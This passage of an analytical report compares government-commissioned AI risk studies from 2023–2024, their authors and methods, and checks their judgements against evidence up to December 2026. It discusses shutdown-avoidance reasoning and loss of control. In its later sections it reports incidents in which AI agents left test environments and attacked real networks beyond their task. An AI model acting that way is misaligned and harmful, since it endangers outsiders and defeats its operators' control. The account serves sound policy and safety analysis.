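The second concern rests partly on mathematical models of agents with randomly chosen goals. In a simplified example, an agent that lets itself be shut down can reach one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among three others. If the agent's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3/4 probability that its favourite requires staying on, so that it will prefer to avoid shutdown even if no one gave it a desire to survive. With 99 outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the probability rises to 99 per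 cent.

The calculation is weak because it assumes the system's goal is random. Developers choose how to train a system, and if they succeed in making it value obedience, the calculation no longer applies. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* cites evidence that more capable systems sometimes find more ways to satisfy an objective without doing what their developers wanted, but also that better training had made some newer models easier to control.

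Bengio's group added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have spread irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The UK government had similarly distinguished loss of control from catastrophe. Harris and colleagues were more worried because they were writing mainly about AGI.

### How much method explains

| Study | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Response |
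|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Current abilities too weak; experts divided about the future | Some help with laboratory tasks; no comparison with web search | More research |
| Harris and colleagues | AGI could seek power; no direct evidence that it would be dangerous or safe | AI could help design and carry out attacks | Licensing and a compute cap |
| Willis and colleagues | Disempowerment possible; likelihood deeply uncertain | AI could worsen pandemic risk; little evidence on engineered pathogens | Research, dialogue and planning under uncertainty |
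| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* | No significant risk from current systems; experts divided about the future | No clear evidence of more help than the internet; future threats hard to rule out | No policy advice |

Some of the differences result directly from the reports' methods. Bengio's report reviewed published research, which would usually miss what laboratory staff told Gladstone because employees seldom publish such accounts. Bengio had also kept companies out of the interim process. His report did not cover whether a particular laboratory could protect its models, but this is not evidence against what Gladstone's sources claimed.

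A review that must satisfy dozens of experts also tends to make statements that few of them would reject. This makes its firm conclusions more credible, especially the one about existing systems, but the review can obscure a well-founded minority view by attributing it only to "some experts".

Most of the differences in the last column come from the instructions each group received. The State Department asked for an action plan, and the report it commissioned provided one. Bengio's group could not have recommended licensing even if all 75 contributors had wanted it, so its report does not show that they disagreed with the action plan.

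Differences in method explain only part of the disagreement. Bengio's contributors used the same body of research and followed the same rules, but disagreed about whether loss of control was likely or implausible. They attributed many of their differences to their expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and whether those measures would work. More interviews or a longer literature review could not have settled these questions in 2024.

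The agreement about existing models is also weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. The UK's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat for Bengio's report, and the studies drew on much of the same small literature, so an experiment cited in two of them is still only one piece of evidence.

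## Who wrote the studies, and whose views were they?

The two governments obtained their studies in four main ways. British civil servants wrote the UK papers and asked outside experts to comment. A taskforce inside a British ministry hired researchers and contractors to test models. A standing board of security experts advised the State Department, and a small company wrote the action plan for the department under contract. The government chose the subject in every case, but who was responsible for the text varied more.

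| Arrangement | Who chose the question | Who checked the text | Who could refuse publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper | UK government, as summit host | Eight outside reviewers, who could only comment | UK government |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | The Prime Minister, who set its mission | Its chair, Ian Hogarth, who wrote its progress reports | Ministers, since the Taskforce belonged to their department |
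| International Security Advisory Board | Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state | The board itself | The State Department, within the limits of a law that favours publication |
| Gladstone AI | The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation | Gladstone, after American weapons experts had looked for weaknesses | Unclear; the State Department did not prevent it |

### The reviewers of the UK paper

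The main discussion paper has no named authors, but the UK government thanked a review panel of eight people. Two of its members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were among the researchers most worried about losing control of AI. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend, and had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was a prominent critic of warnings that AI might cause human extinction. John McDermid of the University of York specialised in the safety of critical computer systems, and Alexander Babuta studied national security at the Alan Turing Institute. The other three worked for AI companies: Sara Hooker at Cohere, William Isaac at Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face.

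The panel's opinions ranged widely. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* quotes a social media post according to which Christiano saw a 50 per cent chance of "doom" once AI reaches human level. The article is hostile and the figure is second-hand, but few people would dispute that he and Narayanan held very different views.

A panel with mixed views improves a paper only if its members can change the text. The government named the UK paper's reviewers but did not publish their comments, so readers cannot tell whether Narayanan thought the draft alarmist, whether Christiano thought it complacent, or whether the civil servants listened to either. Bengio's international report was more open about disagreement, because its panel members could have their objections printed at the end. Bengio also kept companies out of the interim edition, whereas three of the UK paper's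 eight reviewers worked for AI companies.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In April 2023 the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Covid vaccines. Its main job at first was to give Britain its own capability in large AI models and get public services to use them, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan, mostly as a way to win the public's trust.

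The emphasis changed in June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and told him to focus on safety research before the summit. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The holdings in safety tools matter because an investor in them could profit from exaggerating the danger.

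When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted more than 50 years in its first progress report, in September, and 150 at the end of October. This measure is crude because a few veterans and many newer researchers can give the same total. Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organizations that work on AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became research director.

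By its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce had eleven partner organisations. ARC Evals (part of Christiano's centre), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research worked mainly on catastrophic risks or loss of control. Trail of Bits provided cybersecurity expertise, and Gryphon Scientific provided biosecurity expertise. The Collective Intelligence Project was to develop tests for social harms, and OpenMined builds tools for giving researchers access to models and data. The others were RAND and the AI companies Faculty and Advai. The Taskforce had also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms. For the summit, its team prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce's work continued afterwards in the AI Safety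 Institute.

Some of the partners were paid contractors. The government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2023), records a direct award of £487,325 to Faculty for work from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit ended. It also lists £406,100 to Trail of Bits for six weeks' work on tests of models' cyber abilities. Together the two contracts cost less than 1 per cent of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that Gryphon had joined in October. In December the institute gave Gryphon a contract that grew by half to £392,487 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

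The Faculty award is the hardest of these to assess. In its official notice of the award, *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that only Faculty could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". It linked the work to "a unique capability" of the company but gave no further details, so a competitor could not tell whether it had the same capability. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had welcomed the Taskforce in the press release that announced it. With eight weeks left before a summit, officials may simply have turned to a company they knew, but outsiders cannot check this from the notice.

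### The Gladstone contract

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded an AI company in 2016 and had friends at OpenAI. In 2021 they founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, and started briefing the US government. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that their audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. Office after office referred them to somebody else.

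In late 2021 they reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Jeremie Harris and Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau issued a tender for a report to help it decide whether to monitor AI.

The U.S. State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* is probably that tender. In it, the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund invited American companies, universities and non-profits to assess the "proliferation and security risks associated with advanced AI". Applicants had to cover accidental and intentional harm, much like the action plan's division between loss of control and weaponisation. If this is the right document, officials had settled the study's outline before Gladstone won the tender. But Gladstone had already briefed those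 officials, so it may have influenced the question the department paid it to answer.

The State Department commissioned the report in November 2022 for $250,000, according to public records that TIME cited. Gladstone had four people and spent thirteen months on the plan. If all four had worked on it full time, the contract would have paid about $4,800 per person per month, before any other costs, so the firm very likely depended on other income, such as its briefings for government employees. Faculty's two-month contract was worth more than twice as much, about $609,000 at the exchange rate in Gryphon's contract notice. The department got 247 pages and a far-reaching legislative programme for a small sum, so the price is weak evidence of how much it expected from the study.

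The plan became public two weeks after Gladstone delivered it. The department either agreed to publication or did not prevent it. It did not answer several requests from TIME for comment on the report, and did not reveal whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. Later notices suggest that the bureau did take on part of the subject. The U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* offered $4 million from the same fund for work on AI that deals with molecules, with a deadline in November 2024. The U.S. State Department (2026) again invited proposals on safeguards for such models in May 2026, through the bureau's successor. The action plan may not have prompted either call.

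Beall had left Gladstone to found Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections), and he launched it the day the plan came out. It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024 and hoped to raise millions of dollars, but did not disclose any funding commitments. The move gave readers a reason to see the plan as part of a campaign, which was unhelpful because the plan's evidence came largely from anonymous interviews. His departure does not show that he distorted the study, since people who become convinced of a danger often start campaigning against it.

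The government continued to hire Gladstone. HigherGov's *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* lists a three-year Air Force contract from June 2025, capped at just under $5 million, for which Gladstone was the only bidder.

### The advisory board's study

In the same month as the Gladstone tender, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, also requested a study from the State Department's own advisory board, according to ExecutiveGov. Jenkins oversaw the bureau that hired Gladstone. The department itself announced the board's report in November 2023. Nextgov reported that it was 68 pages, about a quarter as long as Gladstone's plan.

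The board had several advantages. It already existed, so nobody had to win a contract by persuading officials that the problem was urgent. Because it dealt with arms control as a whole, it considered how AI could help with inspections as well as with building weapons. The public can also generally see such boards' reports under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, unless secrecy or another exemption applies. Gladstone also had advantages as a contractor. It could spend more than a year on one subject and talk to worried laboratory staff, some of whom would probably have been reluctant to speak to government advisers.

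A department routinely publishes the work of its own board but has no similar routine for a contractor's report. The department would therefore probably have announced the board's report and kept quiet about Gladstone's even if the two had recommended the same things, although the board's milder conclusions were certainly easier to announce.

### What the disclaimers did

Harris and colleagues stated on the action plan's title page that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or the US government. The UK government warned at the start of its discussion paper that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the paper's reviewers. The Frontier AI Taskforce included no such disclaimer in its first progress report. The government published that document as an "independent report", although the Taskforce described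 itself there as "functionally a part of" the ministry.

The American notice makes clear whose views the plan contains, because it assigns responsibility to three named people. The British notice leaves no one responsible for the paper, so the government, the reviewers and the unnamed civil servants who wrote it could all decline to defend any particular sentence.

One reason governments might distance themselves from a study is to let its authors speak freely. The action plan fits this explanation well, since it is hard to imagine the State Department itself proposing prison for people who publish model weights. Harris and colleagues also warned that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed checking by specialists, which is easier for an adviser to admit than for a government. The explanation fits the British paper less well, because it also had a disclaimer but proposed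 no rules. A disclaimer does not give civil servants much freedom if ministers still decide what they can publish. Even Gladstone met resistance to the word "extinction", though the word did appear in the plan.

Another explanation is that distancing lets a government take credit for a study without having to act on it. This fits the British case better than the American one. The UK government presented its paper as a resource for everyone at the summit, refused to adopt it as policy, and later credited its risk reports with laying the groundwork for an international agreement. The State Department avoided any obligation to carry out Gladstone's plan, but it took no credit. Instead, Gladstone gained prestige, because newspapers could call its plan a government-commissioned report whatever the title page said.

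Officials did not need to be calculating to distance their governments from the studies. A contractor cannot make foreign policy, and a department that pays for outside advice will usually want to make clear, before reading it, that the contractor does not speak for the government. The distancing probably mattered more afterwards, because it let each government decide case by case whether to mention a study, and say nothing without consequence.

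### Were the authors chosen to find risk?

Critics in Britain made this charge before the summit met. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), they pointed to links between the Taskforce and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often give priority to catastrophic risks. Their main example was Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised ARC, whose evaluation team became a Taskforce partner. The ministry did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

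*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, focused on business connections. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative on the summit and vice chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, had taken leave from his company Entrepreneur First. Its investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders.

These connections could distort advice in opposite directions. An organisation that tests models for catastrophic abilities gains work when governments worry about catastrophes, while an investor in AI companies would normally lose money under strict rules. Some critics reconcile these incentives by arguing that large companies like talk of distant dangers because it draws attention away from present harms and leads to rules that only they can afford. That may be true of some companies, but the UK paper also discussed bias,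 disinformation and lost jobs, and proposed no rules. Christiano's position is the more serious problem, because he advised the Taskforce and reviewed the government's paper while the Taskforce was working with part of an organisation he had co-founded. The Taskforce promised to apply the ministry's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to its appointments, but that does not show how officials handled his case.

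By 2025 the charge was also coming from the White House, where David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global campaign of "propaganda" (Fortune, 2025). He cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harm. That difference could have many causes, including economic growth and what people feel free to tell a pollster, and it is not evidence about who wrote the government studies. Fortune also printed a reply that defended the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

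Officials can end up with mostly worried experts without preferring them. If 80 of the 100 people able to test a model for dangerous abilities were seriously concerned about those abilities, a ministry that picked eight of the 100 at random would get six or seven concerned people on average. The advice may still lean towards alarm, but in that case the cause is the make-up of the field, since people who think a danger is small seldom spend their careers measuring it. Four of the Taskforce's eleven partners worked mainly on catastrophic risks or loss of control, which is a large share but still a minority.

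The studies' findings are a better test of bias than their authors' views or funding. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $25 million, according to The Daily Beast, yet the RAND researchers who compared six hazards for Homeland Security called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and recommended little beyond research, dialogue and planning. Bengio was one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, but the report he chaired found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of it. If funders or personal opinions had dictated the results, both reports should have been more alarming.

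Officials' choice of question had a clearer effect. The UK government wrote that its paper "focuses on evidence for risks", and the State Department's bureau asked for an assessment of risks. NTIA, which had to cover benefits as well, advised against restricting open-weight models for now. The charge is strongest against Gladstone, because its founders were already worried, spent a year looking for an office that would listen, and then won the tender that followed their briefings. That history makes the firm's conclusions predictable, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

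## Which risk judgements have been borne out?

By December 2026, the 2023 and 2024 studies looked mostly right about the kinds of danger AI would pose, but they had given governments little idea of how soon to expect them. Models could now break into well-defended simulated networks without human help. There was still little evidence on biological weapons. Some models had acted against outsiders during tests, though their operators could still stop them.

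### Autonomy

In October 2023, the UK government wrote that AI agents often got stuck in loops. It thought better scaffolds and longer memory might fix this, but did not say when.

ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners, became the non-profit METR, which has since measured how agents improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR hires experts to do most of them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human times.

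*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every 4.7 months. The 12-hour figure is rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. But even 5 hours would be 75 times GPT-4's horizon. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

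Some of this growth was easier to achieve than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. The increase from 4 minutes to 30, a factor of 7.5, was therefore a modest achievement. The further increase from 30 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 24, is better evidence of progress.

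A 50 per cent success rate is also a low bar. Gary Marcus, whom the UK government had cited for the sceptical view in 2023, made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026. Requiring a higher success rate can shorten the horizon considerably. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

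METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, points out from METR's own account that a computer can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. The gap is probably real, since OpenAI sells agents and has little commercial reason to understate their success.

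*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). "Stuck in loops" thus no longer describes agents doing well-specified software tasks, but they still often fail when the task is open-ended.

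The UK government had also warned that AI might speed up its own development and leave less time to prepare. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the warning, but it comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

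### Cyberattack

Annex B of the UK papers gave a 25 to 35 per cent chance that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, says that in the autumn of 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had conducted "almost entirely". Taken literally, the annex was narrowly right to call full automation unlikely.

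The best controlled evidence comes from the UK institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks for models to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. The Zero Energy network, whose results AISI published in December, has stronger defences, no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI gave each model access to the network but no login credentials, and told it only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

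| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the runs are independent, twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent. The newest model was reliable on at least this one network, and a 50 per cent horizon cannot show that reliability.

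The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than it intended. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched for intruders. Some Windows defences were off, and the network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But AISI suspected that the models could do more than it had seen, and a skilled person steering them might do better still.

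Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, Help Net Security reported. This bears out the UK government's expectation that future systems might carry out attacks autonomously. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human, so its results do not test Annex B's most confident judgement, that AI would almost certainly help less sophisticated attackers do things previously beyond them. The test network also had no human defenders, so the results do not show whether attack or defence gains more from AI.

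Haigh also cited an AISI estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. That fits Annex B's view that open models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. But such a short lag gives less support to NTIA's advice on open weights, which depended on officials having time to react before an open model acquired a dangerous ability.

### Biological misuse

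In 2023, the UK government found that a comparison between AI models and web search was missing. A randomised trial published in February 2026 made that comparison in a laboratory with 153 novices. Some had access to models from mid-2025 and others had only the internet. The trial found no significant difference between the groups on its main outcome.

This is better evidence than the literature reviews of 2023 and 2024 could draw on. It supports the UK government's judgement that existing models added only limited risk and that serious obstacles to laboratory work remained. It also counts against any claim that models of that generation could turn most beginners into competent biologists.

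The warning from Bengio's group about statistical significance applies here too. If AI help doubled the share of novices who completed a difficult project, from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would show a significant difference only about one time in five.

The models have changed as well. According to Lee, the leading time horizon on METR's software tasks, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Skill with software may not carry over to a laboratory, where a novice must handle cells and notice contamination, so nobody can calculate from these figures how much a 2026 model would help there. Someone would have to repeat the trial and include participants with scientific training, whom a model might help more or less than it helps novices. Until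 then, the State Department advisory board's forecast that AI is likely to lower the barriers to biological weapons remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Loss of control and laboratory security

In July 2026, an AI model left its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, according to Booz Allen, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the models in the evaluation came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a human attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous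 capabilities* (2026) describes the case as one of several across the sector.

The UK government said a system would need both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control. The incidents are good evidence of the ability, at least against the precautions in place at the time. They also fit the argument by Harris and colleagues that a capable system can do harm without any hostile aim.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of a disposition to seek power. The operators had set the models to work on cyberattacks, and the models went further than anyone had intended. A badly bounded test could produce that result even if a model had no tendency to seek influence beyond the task. Breaking into a network is also far from controlling an army or a financial system. And people could still intervene. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access,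 introduced live monitoring, and had resumed most of its evaluations by October. The systems acted against their operators' intentions, but the operators could still stop them, so the incidents met only half of the usual definition of loss of control.

On laboratory security, the incidents lend weight to the doubts Gladstone's source had about containing AGI. Other laboratory staff feared theft, and the UK government shared that concern when it wrote that developers needed to invest much more to stop the best-resourced attackers. The incidents do not test that fear, and the lack of a known theft would not refute it, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice.

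### The catastrophe that did not happen in 2024

The researchers Gladstone polled in December 2023 estimated a 4 to 20 per cent chance that the world would enter a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. No such catastrophe happened that year, but with probabilities this low, that is only weak evidence that the estimates were wrong.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true annual risk is 4 per cent or 20 per cent. The chance of a quiet year is 0.96 on the lower estimate and 0.80 on the higher one. After a quiet 2024, the probability that the lower estimate is correct rises from 50 per cent to

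0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 55 per cent.

If the risk stays constant, two more quiet years would raise the probability that the lower estimate is right to about 63 per cent, and it would take 17 quiet years in all to pass 95 per cent. The quiet year in 2024 supports an estimate of zero risk only slightly more. If that estimate and the 20 per cent estimate start out equally likely, the probability of zero risk rises to about 56 per cent.

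Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because the poll asked only about entering a path to catastrophe, not about catastrophe itself. The evidence does count against anyone who was nearly certain of disaster in 2024, but none of those polled were that confident. Their figures would have been easier to test if the question had named an event and a deadline, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed more than a thousand people before the end of 2025.

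### Errors of speed and errors of kind

| Judgement | Made by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get stuck in loops | UK government, 2023 | Right then; out of date for well-specified software tasks |
| AI could speed up AI development | UK government, 2023 | Right, on evidence from one company |
| AI may carry out cyberattacks autonomously | UK government, 2023 | Right |
| AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 | Annex B, 2023 | Right, narrowly |
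| Capable systems may do harm without a hostile aim | Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Right, in tests |
| AI is likely to lower barriers to biological weapons | Advisory board, 2023 | Open |
| Laboratories could not stop a determined thief | Laboratory staff, 2024 | Untestable from public evidence |
| Humans could lose control permanently | UK government, 2023 | Untestable so far |
| A 4–20% chance of entering a path to catastrophe in 2024 | Laboratory staff, 2023 | Practically untestable |

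None of these judgements has proved plainly wrong, but most of them say that something "may" or "could" happen and give no date, so hardly any outcome could have refuted them. Annex B gives probabilities and a deadline, which makes its claims easier to test.

AISI later made the clearest mistake when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test it had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two did by the end of the year. AISI had tested frontier models for three years and knew what the test contained, so forecasters with less information could hardly have expected to do better. Haigh now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the cyber sections of all the studies.

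The commissioned studies were more accurate about which risks would emerge than about how quickly, mainly because they left timing out. The lists from 2023 and early 2024 included autonomous hacking, AI that accelerates AI research and systems that exceed their instructions, but they did not indicate that autonomous hacking would arrive before good evidence on biological weapons. Some warnings may also have overstated the risk. In biology, the one trial so far found that AI helped novices less than the more alarming warnings implied.

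The UK government missed one kind of risk. It had treated evaluations as unreliable, but did not consider that a realistic evaluation, with capable agents and a connection to the internet, could itself harm people outside the test.

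## How much did the UK papers shape Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute?

The UK papers probably influenced how the British government described AI risks at the Bletchley summit and in the founding document of the AI Safety Institute. They had much less effect on the government's decisions. It had set the summit's agenda before releasing the papers, the institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and AI companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models earlier in 2023.

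### What the government had already decided

The government announced most of its plans for the summit in the two months before it released the papers on 25 October 2023.

- 24 August 2023: it named the venue and said the talks would seek agreement on "rapid, international action" on safety at the frontier, according to a release that Bletchley Park (2023) republished.
- 4 September: the UK government published five objectives, starting with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Another was to find areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models.
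- 25 September: it published an introduction to the summit, which defined frontier AI and gave priority to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control.
- 16 October: the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme listed the topics of eight roundtables. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society.

The published papers therefore cannot explain the agenda, but drafts might. GO-Science (2023) researched Annex A between April and September, so its findings could have reached the officials who planned the summit. There is one small sign that ideas also moved the other way. GO-Science wrote that it used "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which suggests that the definition came from elsewhere in government.

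The Declaration was not yet final when the papers came out. On 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, promised to "push hard" for a first international statement on the nature of the risks. 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the text only six days later, so diplomats must have drafted much of it by 26 October.

### What the Declaration committed countries to

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify common risks and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own risk-based policies, which could include tests, better evaluation methods and more expertise inside government. They promised to support an international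 research network and meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

The Declaration left countries free to do very little. It allows their approaches to differ with national circumstances, and it has no enforcement mechanism and no deadline apart from the next meeting. Governments only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could have released a powerful model the following week without testing it, and neither the company nor its government would have broken a specific promise. The Declaration does not mention licences, compute thresholds, open-weight models or human extinction.

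Participants did discuss stronger measures, none of which came from the discussion paper. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these ideas, which they put off until later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or test models during training as well as before release. Harris and colleagues later recommended a similar burden of proof to the US government.

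### How closely the wording matches

The table compares the UK papers with the Declaration and with the roundtable summaries that the UK government published on the first day of the summit. The last column gives the closest match in the summit's introduction or programme.

| Subject | UK papers | Summit text | Earlier match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of frontier AI | General-purpose models only | Declaration: the same models, plus narrow AI that could cause harm | Introduction, which also includes narrow AI |
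| Control | AI might have both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control | Declaration: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Introduction: systems "aligned with our values and intentions" |
| Misuse | Lower barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors" | Roundtable 1: attacks slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors" | None |
| Limits of current AI | Agents get stuck in loops and struggle with long tasks | Roundtable 3: systems generally fail to plan over time towards a goal | None |
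| Existential risk | Annex A: "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat | Roundtable 3: "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat | None |
| Slowing development | No proposal | Roundtable 3: restrictions or "potentially even a pause" may be suitable | None |
| Democracy | AI may reduce trust in elections and institutions | Roundtable 4: "existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality | Programme mentions election disruption |

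The Declaration follows the introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) more closely than it follows the discussion paper. This shows most clearly in its treatment of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. The introduction and the Declaration both cover narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but the discussion paper leaves them out. If diplomats had worked from the discussion paper, they would have had to add these systems back.

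The roundtable summaries have more in common with the papers, especially on existential risk. Annex A and the summary of the roundtable chaired by Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, both use the unusual phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" about the same danger. Two groups are unlikely to have chosen those words independently within a week, so Annex A probably influenced the summary, though not necessarily the discussion. British officials published the summaries after going through the points with each chair, so they may have supplied the wording themselves, and Teo and her guests may never have used it.

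The participants were also willing to go further than the papers. The summary that contains the borrowed sentence also includes the suggestion of a pause, which no earlier British document for the summit had proposed.

### Who cited the papers

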